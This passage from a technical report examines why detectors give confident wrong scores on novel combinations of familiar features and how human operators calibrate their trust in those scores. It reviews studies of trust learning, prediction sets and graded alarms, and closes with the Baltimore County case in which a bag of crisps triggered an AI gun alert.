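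These tests again use new classes. An unknown object can produce a strange pattern because the network has to assign its pieces to classes it knows. Two known objects that have never appeared together are a different problem, and OCO's scoring seems poorly suited to it. For a new pattern, the familiarity score is the highest confidence in any slot, so if the network is 95% sure of a dog in one slot, the image scores 0.95 whatever else it contains. For an image with only one class, OCO multiplies the highest slot confidence by the confidence for the whole image, so 95% and 90% would give 0.86. The unseen pair would therefore get a higher familiarity score than an ordinary picture of a dog.

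A designer could instead warn the operator whenever the pattern is new, but this would probably cause many false alarms. Six slots and 200 classes allow about 96 billion patterns, and OCO treats "dog 4, cat 2" and "dog 3, cat 3" as different. The slots can also produce wrong labels, such as "slug" and "stick insect" for one photograph of a kelpie, a breed of dog.

### What familiar examples can teach a detector

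Telling a harmless new combination from a truly novel input is hard partly for mathematical reasons. Fang, Li and Lu proved a necessary condition for learning to detect novel inputs in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), along with several theorems showing that such learning is impossible in some settings. They also found that some of these theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

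*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions make detection possible. In its setting, a method receives examples only from the familiar source. Detection is learnable if some method can get as close as we like to the lowest possible error rate, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. It is *uniformly* learnable if we can also say in advance how many examples the method needs.

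The weakest assumption considered, that the regions containing familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, is not enough to guarantee accurate detection. Suppose familiar inputs take a large but unknown number of values between 0 and 1, and novel inputs always take one other value. When a value missing from the training examples appears, the method can't tell whether it is the novel value or a familiar one it hasn't seen. If a share α of inputs is novel, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. With 10% novel inputs, that limit is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything is wrong 10% of the time.

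Stronger assumptions make detection possible. All the rows below also assume no overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and novel inputs | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how abruptly either source's density changes | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
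| The familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its source has a density | Yes | No |

When the gap τ is known, the method draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and flags every input outside the balls. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms decrease as more examples fill the familiar region.

If a detector codes each part as 1 when present and 0 when absent, any two different combinations are at least 1 apart, so the method works with a τ just below 1. But it then flags every combination missing from the training set, including harmless ones that the familiar source has not produced yet. Fixing this could take a very large training set because there are so many possible combinations. Real networks also have to extract the parts from an image first, and they may lose that separation in the process.

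The theorems therefore do not rule out detecting new combinations of familiar parts, but they show that a designer has to add some knowledge about which combinations matter. CoOD does this by assuming that a cup's parts should be arranged like those of some known cup.

### Whether an ensemble would disagree

Whether an ensemble disagrees about a new combination depends on how the training data presented the parts. In the two-cue missile ensemble, the models disagreed about one cue alone because the cues had always appeared together in training. Disagreement is less likely when three cues that always appeared separately in training are combined, because every model has learned how much weight to give each cue and may simply add the weights.

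Suppose five models give each cue log-odds between 2.5 and 3.5. Their scores for one cue range from 0.924 to 0.971, a spread of almost five percentage points. For all three cues together, their log-odds range from 7.5 to 10.5, but their scores range only from 0.9994 to 0.99997, a spread of about 0.05 points. The spread in log-odds has tripled, yet a display of scores would show almost no disagreement. An engineer could avoid this by measuring disagreement in log-odds instead of scores.

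There appear to be no direct tests of how much the models in an ensemble disagree on unseen combinations. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* reports that uncertainty about new classes rose as the ensemble grew, but that measure includes each model's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between models. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests unseen combinations of attributes. Almost no type of network handled new pairings of shape and size well in any of the datasets that had them. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the networks made the same mistakes.

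Two other results suggest that models might well agree when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process linked items, such as points along a path. Separately trained ensemble members learned very similar functions and kept agreeing on altered data, even as their errors grew. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves that a classifier relying on background features can be highly confident about an input that has a familiar background but none of the class's own features. If every member had learned to associate water with boats, they might all classify an empty lake as a boat. Li and colleagues object to output-based scores, and they extend that objection to ensembles.

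### Signals and kinds of input compared

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Percentages are AUROC, and the figures for the top score and part consistency come from Liu and colleagues. The tests used different data, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Signal | Far from the training data | New class | Novel conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 90% on unrelated photographs, but can saturate on scaled-up inputs | 75% on new bird species | 55% on misplaced parts, 69% on related objects |
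| Distance from training examples | Works if the features preserve a large gap | From 54% (dogs, after training on cats) to 88% (reactor accidents) | 68% for patches on logical faults; evidence missing for unseen pairs of objects |
| Estimated density | Unreliable: some models give unfamiliar inputs higher densities | Unreliable for the same reason | Evidence missing |
| Ensemble disagreement | Little direct evidence | Mixed: total uncertainty rises, but members may still agree | Evidence missing; may shrink as scores saturate |
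| Part consistency (CoOD, including its part score) | 96% on unrelated photographs | 95% on new bird species | 94% on misplaced parts, 75% on related objects; evidence missing for unseen pairs of objects |

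## Whether operators correct a misleading score

For most of the signals compared above, the evidence that they work on new combinations of familiar parts is weak or missing, so operators will sometimes see a wrong, near-certain score with no warning beside it. Such scores would do less harm if people learned from experience to discount them. In the laboratory people learn this quickly, provided every case follows the same pattern and they find out immediately whether the machine was right.

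### Fifty trials with an overconfident AI

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people from an online panel to judge whether an AI was right. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They chose "correct" or "wrong", got immediate feedback, and earned a cent for each good judgment. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could learn only from the confidence figures.

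The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy. The typical confidence figures below are medians calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used.

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
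| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. The reversed group had a much harder time, because high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Of its members, 44% failed to learn, meaning they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups.

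The overconfident AI was unusually easy to correct. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge would have been right 97% of the time. Participants only had to start rejecting answers with confidence below about 75%. Only about one wrong answer in 4,000 would have had confidence of 90% or above, so participants almost never saw one. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to move a threshold, but no threshold would help an operator whose detector gives its highest scores to some of its wrong answers.

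### A model of how people adjust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula in log-odds. If c is the confidence on the display and v is the probability a person privately gives to the AI being right, then:

ln(v/(1−v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1−c))

The number b is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every level of confidence. The number w is their sensitivity to differences in confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the display at face value, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

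After each trial, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to their surprise. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the surprise is g − v, and:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × ln(c/(1−c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong on a trial. In the overconfident group, α_b was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers, so people lost baseline trust faster than they gained it. Suppose someone starts with the average values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and the AI makes an error at 90% confidence. Their trust in the next 90% reading falls from 89% to 82%. Their trust in a 50% reading also falls, from 65% to 55%, because b applies to every reading.

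By the last trial, the overconfident group's average b had fallen to −1.9, while w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. The table uses w = 2.8 to show what these values imply.

| Confidence on the display | Trust before learning | Trust after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% |
| 90% | 89% | 98.6% |
| 99% | 97.7% | 99.998% |

People who had learned to correct an overconfident AI would therefore trust its highest confidence scores more than they did at first. In this experiment they would be right to, because the AI's most confident answers were nearly always correct. The model of participants' behavior matched their choices on 75% of trials, so it describes that behavior fairly well but leaves a good deal unexplained.

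In the reversed group, people who learned the relation ended with an average w of −2.15, and those who did not ended at 0.01. The non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. Their learning rate was 0.015, compared with 0.50 among the learners, so their sensitivity hardly changed after the AI's errors.

### Why a novel input could defeat this learning

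Li and Steyvers did not test novel inputs, so what follows is an inference from their model. Their formula includes the displayed confidence but not the kind of input. An operator who has learned from familiar cases would therefore apply the same correction to a novel one, and nothing on the display would suggest otherwise. Suppose a missile-warning officer has learned that scores above 0.99 are nearly always right. If a glint of sunlight then produces three familiar cues and a score of 0.99985, that experience gives the officer a reason to believe the score.

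A single correction for all inputs also can't fix this afterwards. If the officer finds out about the error and trusts the detector less, the officer will also put less trust in its sound scores on familiar inputs. A run of correct scores on those inputs would then restore the trust before the next glint. To do better, the officer would have to learn separately how far to trust the detector on glints, which would require some way to recognise them.

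The officer may also find out too late, or never, whether the score was right. Participants in the experiment learned the truth after every trial, while the investigation of Petrov's alarm took six months. A baggage officer who waves a suitcase through because of a low score rarely learns what was in it. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder.

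*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on a model when they have little or no information about its performance. One cue people use is how often the model agrees with them. This cue can expose a bad model if people can judge some cases well themselves. It is less useful to an officer whose only evidence comes from the detector, and agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence of how the detector handles novel ones.

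### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

If people can't discover that scores are inflated, designers could tell them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their minds. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time throughout, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

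In the first experiment, participants did ten practice tasks without feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI then recognised that it was overconfident. On the 30 main tasks, participants with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice more often than those with the calibrated AI. The overconfident AI raised its users' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while the calibrated AI raised its users' accuracy by 11.9 points.

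It would be unfair to call these people gullible, because even with feedback, ten tasks are far too few to tell an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. An AI whose 80% confidence was justified would still get seven or fewer of the ten right about a third of the time.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice tasks whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% of the participants with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. The table compares the people who had the overconfident AI in the two experiments.

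| Measure | Not told, no feedback | Told, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting correct advice) | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's help | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice. They trusted both the AI's answers and its confidence figures less, although its answers were as accurate as in every other group.

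A general warning about overconfidence has the same limitation as temperature scaling. If operators respond by subtracting ten points from every score, the order of the scores stays the same. They need a warning about the particular input to know which scores to discount.

### Rejecting confident accusations

Some people do resist confident AI verdicts. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people online to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. For each account, participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and gave their own on the same scale. One group was told that the AI was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and both figures were roughly true.

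Participants moved further from the AI's verdict when the AI was more confident, and especially when the verdict was "lie". On average, they moved "lie" verdicts about 19 points towards "true" and "true" verdicts about 5 points towards "lie". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume honesty and that a false accusation has negative social consequences. Participants who thought they or the average person could outperform the AI also tended to move further from its verdicts.

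Part of the effect of confidence probably comes from the scale. A person who ignored the AI and left every answer at zero would be more than 40 points from its most confident verdicts and less than 10 points from its least confident ones. The difference between accusations and verdicts of "true" is harder to explain this way. Loconte and colleagues found that the size of people's changes, measured on its own, rose with the AI's confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of "true".

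This resistance did not help people find the AI's mistakes. The more accurate AI rated a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen false one 90% of the time, while the participants working with it did so only 76% of the time. With the less accurate AI, participants did not do significantly better than the AI alone (57% against 54%). Likewise, an officer who is reluctant to believe any report of an attack would reject real reports as well as false ones.

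### Do people rely less on AI in unfamiliar cases?

Even if people can't correct a score directly, they might notice that a case is unusual and trust the machine less. The evidence for this is mixed. According to a one-sentence summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), Chiang and Yin (2021) found in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* that people relied on the model *more* when inputs were unfamiliar, even though it performed worse on them. The summary gives reason to doubt that people become cautious by themselves, but it includes no figures to show how far they go wrong.

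In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) obtained different results in different tasks. They trained one model to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release and another to predict whether they would reoffend within two years. Both models learned only from defendants in their mid-twenties or older, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. They trained a third model to identify people's professions from short biographies and held back the shortest ones as unfamiliar cases. For each task, 1,296 online workers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The models' accuracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar cases.

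In the pretrial task, all six groups of workers agreed less with the model's wrong predictions when the defendant was unfamiliar. In the reoffending task, three of the six groups did. In the profession task, workers who could see the predictions were about as likely to agree with wrong ones in unfamiliar cases as in familiar ones.

Three of the six groups behind the encouraging pretrial result could not see the model's predictions while they judged the cases, so distrust of those predictions can't explain their results. Their own judgments coincided less often with the model's errors on younger defendants, and this may account for much of the result in the other groups. Most groups in the pretrial task also agreed less with the model's *correct* predictions when cases were unfamiliar. People working alone were right on 56% of these cases, not much better than chance, compared with 55% for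 the model. Workers saw the model's verdict and the factors behind it but no confidence score, so the study can't show whether a near-certain score would have overcome their doubts.

Lai and colleagues asked people to decide in advance when to trust a model. They had 240 online workers write keyword rules for social media comments, and the model could report a comment as abusive only if the comment contained one of the keywords. With these rules, a larger share of the model's reports were correct, even when its training data came from a different source. But in that unfamiliar setting, the model and rules together still did worse than the rules alone.

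### Prediction sets

A display could also make overconfidence less misleading by showing a prediction set, a list of possible answers long enough to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The list may contain just "dog" for a clear photograph and twenty breeds and species for a blurred one.

To make such sets, engineers collect labelled examples that were not used to train the network. For each one, they rank the possible answers by score and add up the scores from the top of the list down to the right answer. If "wolf" scores 0.6, "husky" 0.3 and "fox" 0.08, and the animal is a husky, the total is 0.9. The engineers then find a threshold that about 95% of these totals fall at or below. For a new input, the system lists answers from the top until their scores add up to at least that threshold. The version Zhang and colleagues tested, described below, adds a penalty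 to discourage long lists.

The guarantee rests on the same ranking argument as the conformal threshold for reactor accidents. If the new input comes from the same source as the labelled examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the set includes the right answer, however poor the scores are. Like calibration, this is an average over all inputs, so the sets can fail much more often on a small group of them.

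The ranking argument no longer holds for a novel input, because the right answer may be far down the list or not among the network's classes at all. Suppose the missile detector's threshold is 0.97. A familiar cue with a calibrated score of 0.95 falls short of it, so the set contains both "missile" and "no missile". The new combination has an uncalibrated score of 0.99985, so its set contains only "missile" and the display shows no doubt.

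In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested how people use prediction sets. They asked 600 people online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They divided the participants equally into four groups, which saw either no prediction, the network's top prediction with its score, its top ten with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. Twelve of the 16 photographs were unfamiliar to the network because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost.

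On unfamiliar photographs that were still easy for the network, people who saw the single prediction were right about 90% of the time, compared with 86% for those who saw the list of ten and 80% for those who saw prediction sets. The results were very different for unfamiliar photographs on which the network gave the right label a low score. The table groups these photographs by the length of the prediction set, and the accuracy figures are estimates from Zhang and colleagues' statistical model.

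| Display | Right label shown (sets of about 30) | People's accuracy (sets of about 30) | Right label shown (sets of about 91) | People's accuracy (sets of about 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top prediction | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

People did not correct for the single prediction. When it was nearly always wrong, those who saw it did worse than those who saw no prediction, as the volunteers did with wrong predictions about animals in the Serengeti. The list of ten lowered accuracy even more in the last column, by 22 points. People with the single prediction were more likely to search the full set of labels for a better answer, while those with ten options may have assumed the right one was among them.

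Prediction sets prevented this harm, and the shorter ones also helped people find the right label. With the longer sets, people did no better than with no prediction, although the right label was on the screen nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be better in such cases. Each category contained only ten photographs, so the exact figures may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

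The sets probably did well because the test used kinds of novelty, such as blur and snow, that tend to lower a network's scores and so make the sets longer. Among the difficult photographs, the median set had 15 labels without any added damage and 63 with one kind of blur. The extra length was a warning, and the sets still contained the right label for about 80% of unfamiliar photographs in general, even though the guarantee no longer held. A new combination of features that pushes the score close to certainty would instead produce a short set without the right label. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, though they recommend testing images that someone has deliberately altered to fool the network.

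### Pilots with wrong advice

The experiments by Li and Steyvers, Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Loconte and colleagues all used members of the public. Trained operators know more about the task and have more reason to take care. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which shows the condition of the aircraft, and nine had a command display, which shows what the pilot should do.

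Accurate information from either display helped the pilots deal with the ice. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, so their training did not protect them from bad advice. Wrong information did the most harm when it came from a command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Each group had only nine pilots, which makes the difference between the displays less certain. The harm from wrong information fits with Jabbour and colleagues' study, in which clinicians also made worse treatment decisions when they saw wrong predictions.

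Sarter and Schroeder varied how familiar the icing was to the pilots, which is separate from how familiar it was to the aid. If a detector trained on adults gives a wrong score for a child's X-ray, a doctor who knows children's lungs well may catch the mistake. But a pilot in a rare kind of icing may be no better than the aid at judging what is happening. People are therefore least able to correct a wrong score when the case is new to both them and the machine.

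Accurate confidence readings helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's later experiment, but when an aid is wrong about an unfamiliar condition, its confidence reading may be wrong too. Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays in high-risk work unless the aid can be assumed perfectly reliable. In the missile example, a status display would report a bright spot, an infrared colour and a plume-like shape, all in the same place, and leave the officer to consider whether something other than a launch could have caused all three.

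## How rare events, false alarms and workload change the answer

In some of the experiments above, at least half the cases were unfamiliar. In real use, dangerous unfamiliar inputs may be so rare that nearly every warning about them is false. Operators may then learn to dismiss the warnings without reading them, even if the detector works as well as it did in the test.

### One useful warning in 5,600

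Suppose a detector processes a million inputs, ten of which are both novel and dangerous. A novelty flag catches nine of the ten but also fires on 5% of the other 999,990. The operator gets about 50,000 warnings, of which nine matter, or about one in 5,600.

Bayes' rule shows why the share is so small. The flag fires on 90% of the dangerous inputs and 5% of the rest, so a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.05, or 18. This raises the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to only 18 in 100,000. Catching all ten dangerous inputs would raise them only to 20 in 100,000. For half the warnings to be for dangerous inputs, the flag would have to fire on only nine of the other inputs, a false-alarm rate of one in 111,000.

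More accurate novelty detection would not solve the problem by itself, because most novel inputs are harmless. If the million inputs include 10,000 harmless new combinations, a perfect novelty detector would still give 10,010 warnings, of which only 10 would matter.

Such a flag can still be worth having if the danger is great enough. If each check takes a minute, staff would spend about 93 hours for each dangerous input they found. That time is well spent if it prevents a mistaken nuclear launch, but probably not if it finds a penknife in a suitcase. This estimate holds only if staff check the five-thousandth warning as carefully as the first.

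### Why researchers often test at 5%

Many of the tests described earlier set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, which makes it easy to compare methods by how many novel images they miss. The 5% seems to be a convention, and it has no obvious connection to how many warnings a person can handle.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also convenient to measure. In a test set of 10,000 familiar images, 500 exceed the threshold, which is enough to set it fairly precisely. A rate of one in 111,000 would probably produce no false alarms in a set that size, so researchers couldn't tell it from a rate ten times lower.

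The number of warnings an operator can handle depends on the job. If N inputs arrive in a day, each check takes t minutes and the operator has T minutes a day for checks, the highest manageable warning rate is:

T / (N × t)

Suppose the million inputs arrive over a year, or about 2,740 a day, and the operator has ten minutes a day for one-minute checks. The operator can then check at most 0.36% of inputs, while flagging 5% would produce 137 warnings a day. A stricter threshold also misses more, as the results for Aseeri's reactor system showed. Even if the flag in the example still caught nine dangerous inputs at 0.36%, only one warning in about 400 would matter, so an operator with time to check every warning may still not find them believable.

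A designer could cut the number of warnings much further by showing the flag only when the score alone would lead the operator to act. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless inputs have scores that high, and the flag fires on 5% of them. If all ten dangerous inputs also have high scores, the operator gets 59 warnings, of which nine (15%) are about dangerous inputs. But the operator gets no warning about a novel weapon with a score near 0.

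### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) uses J. Meyer's distinction between two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because operators who can't trust silence have to keep checking for themselves.

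Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined data from earlier experiments and found that people more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms was true, and more often relied on silence when silence was more often right. They also checked more when the automation was worse. Checking seemed to depend more on how often silence was right than on how often alarms were, though that difference could be due to chance.

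Wickens and Colcombe tested the effect of trading misses for false alarms. Student pilots kept a drifting cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. They had help from an imperfect alert. In 80 events, the simple on-off version of the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms for 12 pilots, and four misses and 16 false alarms for 12 others.

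The second group did better at both tasks. Their average tracking error was 245, compared with 274 in the first group, probably because they could leave the traffic display alone while the alert was silent. They also detected conflicts more accurately, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89. d′ measures how well people tell targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say yes, and 0 means guessing. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain.

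The cry-wolf effect was small. The second group responded up to a second later in some conditions, but there was no significant delay overall. A separate analysis of response times with on-off alerts suggested that this group depended *more* on the alert, both when it sounded and when it was silent.

These results favour accepting some false alarms to avoid misses, but they come from an experiment in which about half the aircraft were on a conflicting course and about 70% of the second group's alerts were true. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect may grow when fewer than half of alerts are true. A flag that is right once in 5,600 times is far outside the range they tested.

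Operators discover a novelty flag's false alarms much more easily than its misses. A doctor who checks a flagged X-ray and finds nothing odd learns at once that the warning was unnecessary. If the flag misses an unfamiliar input, such as a child's X-ray, the doctor may never find out. Experience will therefore tend to lower operators' compliance with the flag but not their reliance on its absence, even if misses are more dangerous than false alarms.

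### Alarms that state how likely the event is

If people ignore alarms that are mostly false, one remedy is a graded alarm, which uses levels such as "caution" and "warning" to indicate how probable the event is. If level five at Thule did mean a 99.9% likelihood of attack, the system had an alarm of this kind.

*Likelihood alarm displays*, by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), was an early test of graded alarms. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, people did a tracking task alongside the task the alarm was meant to help with. The graded alarm had no effect on their tracking, but when tracking was difficult, they did better on the other task with the graded alarm.

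Wickens and Colcombe found nearly the opposite. They added a middle level to their alert, which turned the border of the traffic display amber or played the words "traffic traffic", but it gave no general benefit. In the first experiment it increased tracking error from 265 to 282, and pilots responded more slowly with it when tracking was difficult. The middle level may have carried too little information. It accompanied 10 conflicts and 11 harmless passes in that experiment, so a pilot who saw amber still had to look at the traffic display to decide.

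Du, Huang and Yang (2019) asked in *Not all information is equal* which facts about an alarm's reliability help people most. Their 60 participants kept a drifting circle on target while a detector searched four drone images for a person. They could see the tracking task or the images, but not both at once. The detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent, and a threat was present in 30% of trials. Each participant used two detectors, one that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time.

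One group knew only these overall figures. A second knew the predictive values, which are the shares of alarms (54% or 78%) and non-alarms (92% or 97%) that were correct. The third knew the hit rate (87% or 93%) and the share of threat-free trials without an alarm (69% or 89%). In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the less accurate detector.

| Information | Relied on silence without checking | Acted on alarms without checking | Total score (out of 15) |
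|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47%, 80% | 32%, 58% | 10.58, 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 84%, 91% | 18%, 48% | 10.97, 12.22 |
| Hit and silence rates | 38%, 60% | 33%, 55% | 9.93, 11.38 |

Showing people predictive values made them more willing to rely on the detector when it gave no alarm, but had no significant effect on how often they acted on alarms. Participants shown hit rates had significantly lower total scores than the other two groups, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. The other two groups scored higher because they tracked better, since all three groups detected threats about equally well. Hit rates are hard to use because people have to combine them with the base rate, which the participants did not know. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport detector that correctly classifies 95% of bags with threats and 95% of bags without them. If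 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are real.

Du and colleagues consider the second group's reliance close to optimal because it was close to the share of silences that were right, but that standard is questionable. If silence is right 97% of the time and all silent cases look the same, checking a random 3% of them has no particular merit. The operator should check either all or none, depending on how burdensome a check is and how harmful a miss would be. The experiment also lacked a group with no information. Schuler later included one and found that people who knew the predictive values adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who did not.

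For a novelty flag, the predictive value would be a figure such as "one in 5,600 of these warnings has mattered". Designers can rarely calculate it because they don't usually know how often dangerous novel inputs occur. Operators who saw the figure might also ignore the flag, unless they were also shown why catching the one case justifies 5,600 checks.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) suggests that the best kind of alarm depends on how accurate the detector is. The analysis covers 18 of the 21 people who searched X-rays of subway passengers' bags, 30% of which contained a target. They used both an on-off alarm and a four-level alarm that ran from "danger" to "safe". With the on-off alarm, people's sensitivity, measured as d′, rose steadily as the detector's accuracy went from 70% to 80% to 90%. With the four-level alarm, it rose between 70% and 80% but fell at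 90%.

The paper attributes the fall to the extra effort of interpreting graded advice from a detector that was nearly always right. Response times showed no reliable difference, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Each accuracy level also had only six people, so a few individuals could have produced the fall. The paper recommends switching between kinds of alarm as the estimated reliability changes. But on a novel input, the system might estimate its reliability as high and give an unqualified "danger" or "safe" when a qualified answer would be most useful.

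Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence labels, but they cite two studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues in which graded alarms helped.

Grading by the detector's score would not help with the three missile cues that never occurred together, because their near-certain score would put them at the top level. Grading the novelty flag is more promising. Suppose the most novel 0.1% of the million inputs get a red flag and the next 4.9% an amber one. If five of the ten dangerous inputs are among the red ones, one red flag in 200 marks a dangerous input, which is still a small share but 28 times higher than with a single level. The other four dangerous inputs that were flagged would be among 49,000 amber warnings.

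### A school alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland, after an AI gun detector mistook the bag of crisps he was holding for a possible gun. He was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice, according to Tsui and Sottile's CNN report, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). The detector, made by Omnilert, searches footage from the schools' security cameras.

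Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its safety manager and a police department official who works with schools had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

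The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. According to a report by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general said that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

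The notification had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The district says that it alerts principals only to keep them informed, and that its safety staff decide whether to call the police. Three officials had already ruled out the possible gun when the officers set out, but by then it had been reported as a person with a weapon. WMAR, a local television station, reported that an officer later showed Allen the image.

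The district's timeline includes no confidence score. *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that four students sued in November 2026, alleging that the detector's confidence was 90% and that Omnilert's own reviewers forwarded the image. No court has tested these claims, and they don't establish that anyone who received the alert saw a score. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) also says company staff review alerts before schools get them, but the district's statement mentions only district reviewers.

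Accounts of the detector's mistake differ too. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* quotes an Omnilert spokesperson who blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Either explanation could describe a combination of features that was missing from the training data, but outsiders can't tell without seeing that data.

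A novelty flag would probably not have kept the police away, because the reviewers had already recognised the mistake from the image. The failure came afterwards, when the principal received the cancellation as a separate message that was easy to miss. A cancellation that replaced the alert on every recipient's screen would be safer. The inspector general similarly recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* explains that the students are asking a court to bar the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations.

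The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The principal still acted on this alert, although the cry-wolf effect would lead us to expect principals to ignore them. That is understandable when a miss could mean a school shooting, but we can't tell from a single case how many other people had stopped reading the alerts.

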